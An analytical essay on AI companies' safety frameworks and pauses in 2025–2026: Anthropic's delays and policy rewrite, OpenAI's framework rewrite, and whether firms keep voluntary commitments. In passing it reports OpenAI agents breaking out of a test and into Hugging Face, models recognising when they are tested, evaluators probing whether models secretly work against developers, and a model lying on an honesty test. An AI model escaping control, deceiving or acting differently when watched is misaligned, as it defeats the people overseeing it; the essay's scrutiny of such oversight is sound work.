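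Sceptics also cite Anthropic's continued product releases, but these are weak evidence against the delay. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, notes that the delay doesn't affect the models already on sale. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, so a run that began in November would not have led to a product for months. Anthropic would therefore have released the same products that autumn whether or not the delay was real.

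The pause in releases is harder to reconcile with those launches. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic stopped the general release of new advanced models, yet it had updated its best existing ones only three weeks before the essay. In Sambad English's narrower account, Anthropic postponed some models that fell short of its standards and limited internal use of one. Customers haven't seen the models Anthropic is holding back, so they can't judge how much the company has given up.

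The 14-day rule, which exempts safety work, would be the hardest measure to check. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic hasn't said anyone will check that staff follow the rule or publish a record of how they used the model. The company also decides what counts as safety work, and the boundary isn't always clear. For example, an engineer might use the new model to speed up the training software for a safety experiment, and colleagues could then use the faster software for other work.

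Tech Trenches also complains that Anthropic presented the delay to investors as a risk and to everyone else as leadership, but both descriptions can be true. The prospectus is the best public evidence that the company delayed something because, as the blog accepts, a false statement there carries legal risk. Anthropic also had less reason to advertise its caution in the prospectus than in an essay calling for new laws. But companies tend to list every risk they can think of, and Anthropic's list ran to about 94 pages, so we can't tell from one item how much the delay mattered.

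### What the delays cost

Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. He calls a six-week delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If Anthropic led its closest rival by three months, the delay would use up almost half of that lead. Anthropic similarly warned investors that training pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors.

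But the delay reduces Anthropic's lead only if its rivals keep going. As another comment under StanislavKrym's post points out, OpenAI had also slowed down because of safety problems that autumn, perhaps by about as much. Its accidents may have let Anthropic wait without losing as much of its lead. If so, an accident at one company can slow down another even if neither consults a framework.

Anthropic could also afford to wait. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. It had also agreed to pay about $450 billion for computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it can't cancel. Spread evenly, that comes to roughly $1 billion a week, whether or not Anthropic trains a new model. If it doesn't, it can still use the chips to serve customers or for other research.

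Shareholders didn't seem worried either. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the essay, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. We can't attribute that rise to the essay, because index funds had to buy the shares that day and careful investors already knew about the delay from the prospectus. Still, the announcement didn't cause a large fall.

After reading the prospectus, thezvi concluded that, apart from accepting embedded evaluators, Anthropic would pace its development only if the whole industry did. The delay and the 14-day rule go a little further than that, because Anthropic adopted both alone. He also understood Anthropic's business plan to depend on using AI to improve AI, and thought the company would lose to rivals if it failed to do so. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing despite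 a short-term disadvantage, but adds that sometimes it doesn't and sometimes it has little choice.

The 14-day rule barely interferes with that business plan. Suppose that a new model makes research 10% faster than the model it replaces (an invented figure). Researchers who keep using the older model during the wait would lose about a day and a half of progress. Even a 90-day wait, the longest initial period that Amodei wants in law, would set them back only about nine days. The rule's main value would be the time it gives people to study a new model before it helps to build another one.

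### Thresholds, accidents and judgement

The nine decisions in the table fall into three groups according to their stated triggers:

- **Threshold:** OpenAI's restrictions on Astra.
- **Accident:** OpenAI's pauses in August and September, and Anthropic's suspended tests and training.
- **Judgement:** the delays to Mythos, GPT-6.1 Astra, Anthropic's next model and its other advanced models, and the 14-day rule.

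The groups overlap, since people also use judgement after an accident. But if thresholds were the usual reason developers slowed down, we would expect developers to have cited a threshold in more than one of these decisions.

Part of the explanation may be that frameworks mostly cover what a model is able to do, while the accidents resulted from what models did when given a task. SaferAI found that measures against a model escaping its developer's control were among the weakest parts of the frameworks it graded. When OpenAI's agents broke out of a test, the company had few written rules for that situation, so executives had to decide what to do.

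OpenAI's accident also exposed a weakness in if-then commitments: a promise to add a safeguard once a model becomes dangerous gives no protection if the developer doesn't notice the danger. According to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki in Constantin's report, OpenAI hadn't been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, because it had underestimated what the model could do.

An accident can also change the thresholds a company uses later. OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August, partly because of the break-in. If a new rule delays a model in 2027, the rule will be the immediate cause, but OpenAI might never have written it without the break-in.

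The table probably misses some delays that thresholds caused. If a release slips by three weeks because a biology filter isn't ready, the developer has no obvious reason to announce it. Pauses after a public accident are much harder to hide. A company might also describe an ordinary delay as a safety measure, which would make the number of judgement decisions too high.

All nine decisions came from the two companies whose frameworks scored highest in SaferAI's grading. That fits the idea that a good framework encourages restraint even when nobody cites a clause, but leaders' worry about AI risk could equally explain both the restraint and the better frameworks. These two companies may also talk about their decisions more than others do.

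### Development still got faster

Despite the pauses, Anthropic was developing AI faster in 2026 than a year earlier. In a review published on 5 November, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast, according to WPXI. Tech Trenches reports that METR's range was 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and that about 80% of the increase probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI.

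The estimate has important limits. Well-specified tasks have clear instructions and a clear measure of success, which much real work lacks. METR found the evidence from staff very hard to interpret, and Anthropic redacted most of the material METR considered most informative. But METR had access that other outsiders lacked, and even the low end of its range would mean that development had accelerated.

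If Anthropic makes twice as much progress in a year as it used to, stopping all progress for six weeks would still leave it with about 1.8 times as much as before. The figure would be about 1.15 at the lower end of METR's range and 2.65 at the upper end. The real effect of the delay is probably smaller, because Anthropic postponed one training run and continued with other research. A single six-week delay therefore wouldn't return the company to its earlier speed on any of METR's figures, though its plans to move more than 100 technical staff to safety work could slow it further.

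Google also seems to have kept going. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four Gemini 4 models released between mid-October and 18 November. The number of releases is a poor measure of progress, since a company can make several products from one large training run. But Google said the last of the four, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on an index of coding agents, so the releases weren't all minor variations.

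Google DeepMind has had a framework since 2024 and has kept releasing models steadily, so having a framework doesn't cause a company to pause. Its models may have stayed below its thresholds, or its safeguards may have been ready on time. It also had no publicly known accident on the scale of the Hugging Face break-in. Google's steady releases and OpenAI's pauses are therefore both what we would expect if accidents have slowed companies more than thresholds have.

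Google's releases also make Anthropic's next decision harder. Anthropic's first six weeks of waiting overlapped with a difficult period for OpenAI, but extending the wait in January would give Google more time to catch up or move ahead.

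## What happens when keeping a commitment becomes costly?

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which removed the rule that might have forced it to delay a model. Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards, but it expected the next ones to be far more burdensome and changed the policy before they were required. That summer, OpenAI also decided to rewrite its framework, to make it stricter. Nine months after removing the rule, Anthropic chose to delay its next model.

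### The old promise and the new text

Until 2026, Anthropic called its policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund quote this wording and note that the policy always had an exception. In 2023 the exception applied only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help stop it. The second version widened the exception to cover cases involving rivals without equivalent safeguards, but Anthropic promised to press the American government for regulation if it used the exception.

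The new policy has no general promise to pause, but Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. Anthropic currently defines this as a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one.

If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can argue convincingly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

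Anthropic hasn't promised to delay in a close race where at least one rival is careless, or where it can't tell how careful its rivals are. It admits that it often won't know which situation it is in. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic seems most likely to face the kind of race in which it has promised least.

| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
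|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready for a dangerous model | Pause, unless the exception for careless rivals applies | Explain in a Risk Report why the benefits justify the risk; delay only in the two situations above |
| Protecting model weights from governments | Required at higher thresholds | Recommended for the whole industry |
| A model that could do an entry-level researcher's job | Anthropic must explain how it has made the risks acceptable | No longer a threshold |
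| Weapons covered | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Chemical and biological |
| Sabotage by AI systems | Not a separate category | A separate category |

Anthropic also took on a new duty to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering some models that only its staff use. It must also acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. But a company could follow these rules and still carry on after reporting that the danger was high.

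### Does pausing alone reduce the danger?

Anthropic presented the change as a response to a collective action problem, one that companies can't solve by acting separately. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation hadn't arisen yet.

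Whether a lone pause helps depends on how rivals respond. Suppose that Heron's developer and one rival each add four percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe if they carry on with weak safeguards, and one point if they pause until better safeguards are ready. (These figures are invented.)

| What happens | Risk from Heron's developer | Risk from the rival | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both carry on | 4 | 4 | 8 |
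| Heron's developer pauses; the rival doesn't react | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Heron's developer pauses; the rival speeds up | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Both pause | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The pause removes three points of risk at Heron's developer, so it lowers the total unless it adds more than three at the rival. It might add that much if the rival hired the paused company's researchers, won its customers and rushed out a stronger model with poor protection. If the rival just carried on as before, a unilateral pause would still make everyone safer.

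The rival might also pause. Let p be the probability that it does, and assume that otherwise it speeds up. The expected total after a pause is then 2p + 9(1 − p), which is lower than 8 whenever p is more than 1/7. On these numbers, even a fairly small chance that the rival pauses too could justify pausing.

Anthropic could reply that it is more careful than its rivals. If Heron's developer adds only two points by carrying on, a pause removes just one, and a slight reaction by the rival cancels that reduction. One critic objected that caution isn't a permanent quality of a company. A developer that matches the pace of its least careful rival is no longer obviously the cautious one.

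Karnofsky (2026) pushed for the rewrite of Anthropic's policy for about a year and led the drafting. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he thought that if Anthropic paused alone, some companies not far behind the frontier would see an opportunity, and that for now the pause would mostly make Anthropic look alarmist. So he doesn't see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both companies would rather both pause than both continue. A rival that would rather both continue gains nothing from an agreement to pause, and probably only a government could stop it.

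OpenAI later described a similar difficulty. It said that pausing its most capable models had hurt it competitively, and that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards, according to InfoCom's Greek report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη*. In September it had called for international standards, partly to solve collective action problems, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

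Yet OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026 without an agreement, usually for a few weeks. The collective-action argument is much more persuasive against a pause lasting years, which Karnofsky feared the old policy would require.

### Pressure on the risk assessment

Karnofsky's other argument concerns two thresholds that Anthropic's models had not yet reached: substantially helping the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states, and dramatically speeding up AI research. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching both within two years. Staff generally understood that the company would then have to protect its weights from state-backed hackers.

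Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing, potentially for years, or slowing down almost as much. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged the highest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible". A talk published by FAR.AI, *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, raised the same doubt about some of the assurances that very dangerous models would need.

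Announcing that a model had crossed one of these thresholds could therefore have badly damaged the company, and Karnofsky saw little public benefit in it. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities, or that the safeguards were on track. He didn't think Anthropic had made any unreasonable judgements, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

Suppose Heron gets an unclear result on a test. The testers can easily assume the worst if crossing the threshold means two more weeks of work on a filter. But if it means stopping development for two years, their colleagues will want to repeat the test, look for flaws in it and hear from another expert. Though each request may be reasonable, nobody would make the same effort to overturn a reassuring result.

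If Karnofsky is right, the framework shaped the risk assessment as well as the safeguards. The more burdensome the consequences of crossing a threshold, the more reason staff have both to prepare for it and to conclude that the model hasn't reached it. When a company reports no crossings, outsiders then can't tell whether its models are safe or its assessors were reluctant to find a crossing.

The pressure should be weakest where a finding places little burden on the developer. Anthropic's precautionary use of ASL-3 for Opus 4 fits this, since the company later judged the burden reasonable.

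OpenAI's treatment of Astra is a better test, because acting on the finding was expensive. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced a possible Critical rating from preliminary results. OpenAI could have waited until its evaluations were finished. Meeting the stricter security standards then took substantial engineering work and caused significant costs and delays to research, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

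So a company can admit that it may have reached a threshold with burdensome consequences. But OpenAI wasn't facing a multi-year halt, and the Hugging Face break-in had just made it riskier to play down a model's hacking ability. We don't know what OpenAI would have announced if its rule had required it to stop until 2028.

Anthropic responded to the pressure by removing the consequence. It could instead have let people who wouldn't be hurt by it, such as outside evaluators, make the judgement. In the new policy, Anthropic agrees that third parties should ideally judge every developer's safety arguments. For now, it requires outside review of its own Risk Reports only when they cover highly capable models and leave out important information, partly because no well-established organisations do this work.

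### Was it a broken promise?

Many critics were angrier about Anthropic's earlier assurances than about its new reasoning, because some people had relied on the promise to pause when choosing where to work. Habryka argued that it had never been a real commitment, because Anthropic could rewrite the policy whenever its leaders didn't want to pause. Hubinger, who had defended RSPs as conditional pauses, replied that the text made clear when Anthropic would pause, and that whether Anthropic might later change it was a separate question. That distinction is valid, but a promise doesn't protect the people who rely on it if the company can cancel it just before it takes effect.

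The blogger thezvi gave Anthropic credit for changing the rule openly and early instead of breaking it later, but he still thought the company should be trusted less for it. Karnofsky wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that a change is bad. However, public anger is one of the few penalties for abandoning a voluntary promise. If critics held back whenever a company had a good reason, the next promise would be even easier to drop.

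The thresholds also hadn't alarmed governments, and people disagreed about why. Anthropic had hoped that evidence of a model reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but it found the test results too ambiguous. Karnofsky concluded that no single threshold is both early enough to prevent serious risk and late enough to convince the world of it. A critic replied that Anthropic hadn't tried very hard, since it had never made a public sacrifice to show how worried it was. A pause would have been such a sacrifice, but Anthropic dropped its promise to pause before anyone could see whether pausing would persuade others.

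Williams and Freund were rather negative at first and became more positive as they studied the new policy. They thought Anthropic was more likely to release models with unacceptable risks because it had dropped its promise to pause, and that a pause could have been a credible warning to others. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They also suggested promises that Anthropic could have made with fairly little sacrifice whatever its rivals did, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or board approval before releasing models above a certain level of ability.

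Karnofsky makes a good case against promising protection that nobody yet knows how to build, but his case against promising any pause at all is weaker. He thinks public goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable, and a promise to delay for up to two months would be both. Later that year, Anthropic chose to delay its next model by at least six weeks, so it could probably have promised a delay of about that length.

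Anthropic may still have a similar duty in Europe. Under the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, which Anthropic has signed, a company goes ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, though the company makes that judgement itself.

### Did rivals weaken their rules?

Many companies had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. Williams and Freund feared some would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, without adopting anything like the Risk Reports in return. Karnofsky hoped others would adopt similar policies. He believed no frontier company would pause for long because of such a document, so he saw little harm in companies admitting this.

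So far, the known changes at Anthropic's two main rivals don't support the fear. Google DeepMind added a new type of capability level in April. OpenAI said in its May Frontier Governance Framework that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and it began tightening its rules in August. OpenAI also had less need to copy Anthropic because it already had a way to relax its safeguards in response to careless rivals.

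The other nine companies with frameworks get less attention and could have softened their wording without much publicity. Somebody would have to compare the frameworks from before and after February 2026 to rule that out.

### The security amendment of May 2025

Anthropic had already loosened a smaller rule on 14 May 2025, when it narrowed the security requirements for ASL-3 eight days before releasing Opus 4.

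The earlier text had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very skilled employees under the influence of a foreign government. Anthropic now excluded any insider who was either sophisticated or state-compromised, so its controls no longer had to stop a skilled engineer with access to the weights from stealing them.

Anthropic explained that the main danger at this level was large numbers of people using a model without its filters. A universal jailbreak was more likely to cause that than theft of the model's weights, which only a few employees might be capable of. The other threat that called for ASL-3 security was AI systems sabotaging the company's work on their own, which they could do without stolen weights.

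These reasons make sense, but Karnofsky's account suggests another. Staff read ASL-3 in two ways, and he thought the stricter reading, which covered such employees, was unrealistic in the time available. The amendment brought the requirement closer to what Anthropic could achieve by the release date.

The timing looks bad but isn't conclusive, because honest corrections also tend to come just before a deadline, when people read the rule closely. It would support Anthropic's explanation if its staff had finished their analysis of insider threats before anyone knew that the controls would fall short.

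Six weeks before this amendment, Anthropic had also dropped its 2023 promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It explained that dangerous abilities don't naturally come in levels, and it published new thresholds for models that would need more than ASL-3. But Anthropic had still barely defined the safeguards for those thresholds when it released Opus 4, a gap the 2023 promise was supposed to prevent.

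### OpenAI's rewrite

OpenAI changed its practice before revising its written framework. In August 2026 it announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing the framework's thresholds, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Much of the document dated from 2023. OpenAI planned closer monitoring, safeguards earlier in development and tougher conditions for scaling up the later stages of training. It said the changes weren't only a response to the Hugging Face break-in.

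OpenAI applied stricter rules without waiting for the new document. According to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, a vice president at the company, said staff couldn't proceed with their training runs until they met the new requirements, however long that took. Help Net Security reported that when an alarm signals a serious security violation, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

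On 29 September, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning that rely on safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power already write them.

A Chinese report, IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, describes a procedure in which a team submits a safety case before it starts a frontier training run. Several senior people, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, review the case, and each can veto the run. The executives in charge of the run answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody responds in time to a high-priority alert, the run should pause automatically.

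Individual vetoes would be a large change from the 2025 framework, under which the safety advisers can't block the chief executive. One worried reviewer could stop a run without persuading the others. But the chief executive might still be able to replace that reviewer, so the veto would be more effective if the board protected the people who held it.

The guidelines also cover behaviour, which the existing thresholds mostly don't. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI wants developers to track whether models recognise when they are being tested, and to set levels of this awareness that would block further work. It also wants them to store records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them, so investigators can rely on them after an incident.

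The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning and don't cover how staff or customers use the models. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices".

By 18 November, OpenAI had reported that it had introduced safety cases and concluded that frontier training should take place without live internet access. It acknowledged that its requirements slowed model releases. Citing the same account, IT之家 reported that the halt after the September incident had lasted 11 days and that a new system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of a command.

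OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a new Preparedness Framework by early December 2026, so the April 2025 version still seems to be in force. The November post describes OpenAI's practices, and the May governance document came out before OpenAI announced the rewrite.

OpenAI's practice now seems to go beyond its formal rules in some respects, which is decoupling in reverse. Outsiders mostly have to take the company's word for this. OpenAI could also drop the new practices without amending its framework, and it isn't clear that California could fine it for breaking a rule it described only in a blog post.

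### Which gave way, the rule or the decision?

Companies' decisions to rewrite their frameworks suggest that the frameworks affect their work, since a company could keep a rule it ignored with little downside beyond some legal risk. Karnofsky expected the rewrite of Anthropic's policy to upset people, but he pushed for it because he thought the old version was distorting the company's safety work every day. The rewrite took about a year, and the old policy kept influencing staff during that time even though one of the people running it wanted to replace it.

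In these cases, Anthropic followed its rules when they required staff time and computing power, but changed them when following them might have meant losing its position in the industry. It built the filters that ASL-3 required. However, it narrowed the rule on insiders when that rule might have delayed a release, and it removed the promise to pause before that promise could stop development for years.

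However, the cases differ in more than cost. Karnofsky thought the strictest security requirements were impossible to meet in time, and a company might drop an impossible requirement even if it cared little about its rivals. Anthropic also added a threshold for AI research in 2024, another for weapons in 2025 and the duty to publish Risk Reports in 2026. If it were simply drifting in the way Vaughan described, we would expect all the changes to loosen the rules.

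At OpenAI, the safety framework and the development work influenced each other within a few months. The Critical threshold helped determine which work on Astra had to stop, and the company is now rewriting its thresholds after an accident they hadn't prevented. If the new framework gives each reviewer a veto, the most informative evidence of its influence would be a training run that a reviewer stopped against the chief executive's wishes.

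## Do companies copy one another's promises, and do they keep them?

Between the Seoul summit of May 2024 and December 2025, nine more companies joined Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in publishing safety frameworks: Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia and xAI. If those nine were mainly following their rivals or satisfying a government, they may have felt less bound by what they wrote.

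### How the frameworks spread

The Seoul pledge explains much of the timing of these frameworks, because its deadline was the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published theirs that month. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports that xAI's draft consisted largely of placeholders, and that a fuller version followed in August, six months late. xAI probably published the placeholders to meet the deadline.

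Every company with a framework had also signed the pledge, but not every signatory had published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had missed the deadline: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM and Samsung published something narrower. Companies that already planned to write a framework had less reason to refuse the pledge, so the pledge may not have prompted all nine frameworks.

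The law may have had more influence on later versions. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. The same year, the European Union finished its code of practice for AI developers and California passed its publication law.

Some parts of the frameworks spread more widely than others. In METR's December 2025 comparison, all twelve companies described some form of oversight and a process for updating the document. Only nine set capability thresholds, which are supposed to trigger extra safeguards. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia set none. The three frameworks METR compared in August 2024 all had thresholds. Only seven of the twelve companies in the 2025 comparison said they would try to draw out a model's full abilities during tests.

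Some of the wording looks borrowed. OpenAI's Critical level for biology covers a model that can help an expert "develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", and Microsoft's covers one that helps an expert "develop a highly dangerous novel threat". Microsoft also rates models low, medium, high or critical, as OpenAI did in its first framework. A shared fear of biological weapons would explain why both companies test for the same danger, but probably not why their wording is so similar. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, though, so the wording may have come through their partnership.

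Cohere's framework covers malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory results and insecure code, and has much less on catastrophes. This difference from other companies' frameworks suggests that Cohere was thinking about its own products rather than simply copying.

The theory of isomorphism also predicts that staff who change employers will carry ideas with them. Nobody seems to have traced who drafted each framework and where those people had worked before, so we don't know how much these moves mattered. The influence of outside advisers is easier to see. METR publishes example frameworks and offers to help companies write their own, and SaferAI helped G42 with its framework. Two companies that followed the same adviser could produce similar frameworks without reading each other's.

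### The Race to the Top

In his November essay, Amodei described how he thinks the Race to the Top works. Anthropic becomes known for a responsible practice, and some people with several job offers choose Anthropic because of it. He asks those recruits to tell the companies they turned down why. Those companies don't want to lose more candidates, so they become interested in the practice.

Amodei says this happens "almost without fail" once a few candidates have passed on the message. He says that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and that people underestimate these effects because nobody coordinates them. He also expects companies to adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and thinks detailed public analyses of risk improve outside oversight.

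The recruitment explanation is plausible because AI companies compete hard for a small pool of researchers. But Amodei doesn't name a practice that spread this way or a company that adopted it. He can see what rivals announce much more easily than why. A rival can also become "much more interested" in a practice and still decide against it.

Rivals' recruitment records could confirm Amodei's account. Companies often ask candidates why they declined an offer, so a researcher could look for answers that mentioned a practice before anyone at the company proposed adopting it. Practices that recruits mentioned should also have spread faster than equally useful ones they didn't mention. The researcher would also need to count the practices that recruits praised but no rival adopted, and there should be very few of these if Amodei is right.

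Recruits can only praise safety practices they know about, and companies keep their measures for protecting model weights largely secret. Competition for recruits should therefore improve published policies more than it improves the protection of weights.

The early history of frameworks doesn't settle whether companies copy one another's promises. OpenAI published its framework three months after Anthropic's, as the theory would predict, but the British government was also encouraging companies to write such policies that autumn.

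### Embedded evaluators

A more recent case of matching has a clearer timeline. In September 2026, Amodei proposed that AI companies allow embedded evaluators, and Anthropic committed to doing so regardless of what its rivals did. Within a week, Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI.

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit reported that the agreement was voluntary and unenforceable in court.

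| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| August | METR begins a review at Anthropic and reports on the Hugging Face break-in for OpenAI |
| 12 September | Anthropic commits to embedded evaluators |
| Within a week | Altman pledges that OpenAI will match this |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House Accord |
| October | California's attorney general subpoenas OpenAI |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI |
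| Later that week | OpenAI announces agreements with four evaluators |

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the November agreements. Apollo Research will study whether selected models, including unreleased ones, could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish its findings.

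ITPro writes that OpenAI admitted political pressure had forced it to act, but it quotes OpenAI only as writing that the work will "also support our commitments under the White House Accord". A company could write that about something it had intended to do anyway.

Judging by the dates, imitation and politics both seem to have played a part. Altman made his pledge before the Accord, the subpoena and the lawsuit, so none of those can have caused it. He was responding to a rival's public proposal. But OpenAI also needed to reassure people after the Hugging Face break-in, and it was already working with METR in August, so it may have been moving in this direction before Anthropic's pledge.

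Political pressure could explain more about how the pledge turned into contracts. OpenAI announced them seven weeks after signing the Accord and within days of being sued. Four such agreements probably take longer than a few days to negotiate, so the lawsuit more likely affected the timing of the announcement than its content. Drafts from before 29 September would strengthen the case for imitation. If OpenAI started negotiating only after signing the Accord, government pressure would look more important.

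OpenAI also hasn't fully matched the practice yet. Amodei proposed giving evaluators access similar to an employee's, but OpenAI gives them access to internal resources such as source code, training data and monitoring systems only "based on what each evaluation needs". It calls the current agreements a first phase and says longer "embedded engagements" will follow.

### Promises to the Biden White House

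Seven companies had already made eight voluntary commitments to the US president in July 2023, and nine more companies had joined by July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked how well the sixteen companies had kept them.

Wang and colleagues turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company limits model-weight access to the staff who need it. Two researchers separately scored every company on every question, using only evidence the companies had published by the end of 2024. The two agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team discussed the rest.

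The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Companies did best on labelling AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92%. Companies that make no sound or image generators got full marks, which raised the average. The eight that do make them averaged 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment. Companies averaged only 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws.

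The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven scored zero. The study reports the average for this commitment as 17% in its summary and 22.9% in its results. The lower figure fits the individual scores. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three requirements, which leaves Amazon and Google with one each, for a total of 8 points out of a possible 48, or about 17%.

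A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Except for the commitment on public reporting, the companies hadn't promised to publish evidence of what they did, and they had good reason to hide security details from thieves. Wang and colleagues acknowledge both points but defend their method by arguing that public promises should come with public evidence.

Wang and colleagues gave points only for published evidence, so a promise that outsiders couldn't check was bound to score badly, however well a company kept it. The results therefore don't support the theory that companies keep the promises outsiders can check, even though all sixteen companies reported what their models can do and few showed how they protect the weights.

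High scores don't show that the commitments changed companies' behavior, either. A company may report what its model can do because that is good advertising. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September 2023. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already suited the commitments better, and they want future signatories to explain what they did differently because of a promise.

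Vague wording made some promises very easy to keep. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with two child protection organisations, even though encryption prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation on its platforms. They gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other conduct seemed to contradict those steps.

### Releases that seemed to break the rules

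Some individual releases raise more direct doubts about whether companies follow their own frameworks. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, describes problems at OpenAI, Google and xAI. The Midas Project is a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and apparent violations of them.

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, which it treated as High in cybersecurity. Its framework seemed to require safeguards to prevent the model from acting against its developer's intentions. In its safety report, OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet this requirement. It argued that the framework was ambiguous and that these safeguards were meant only for models that could also work alone for long periods. OpenAI had no robust way to measure that ability.

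A watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws". California officials would not tell Fortune whether they were investigating.

Gallagher reports that thezvi and Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, both thought the framework was clear. Another independent reader had been unsure whether these safeguards were compulsory, so OpenAI's claim of ambiguity has some support. OpenAI's reasoning is harder to defend. It rated the model High because it couldn't rule out dangerous hacking ability, but it wasn't as cautious about autonomy, where it also couldn't rule out the danger.

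Google's case concerns a missing report. In its framework, Google promises new tests when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, it released a new version of Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that spends longer on hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of reasoning puzzles on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%.

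When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. Google later added that it had run further tests and found the model safe to launch. A week after releasing Deep Think, Google introduced Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro from the start. If so, the public used a new frontier model for seven days with only its predecessor's evaluations available. But Google may have kept its promise to test the model, since it says it ran further tests, which it didn't publish.

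xAI had set itself a numerical limit. In August 2025, it said it wouldn't release a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. xAI replied that the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher thinks the danger of losing control may be greater with such models, because they carry out tasks themselves.

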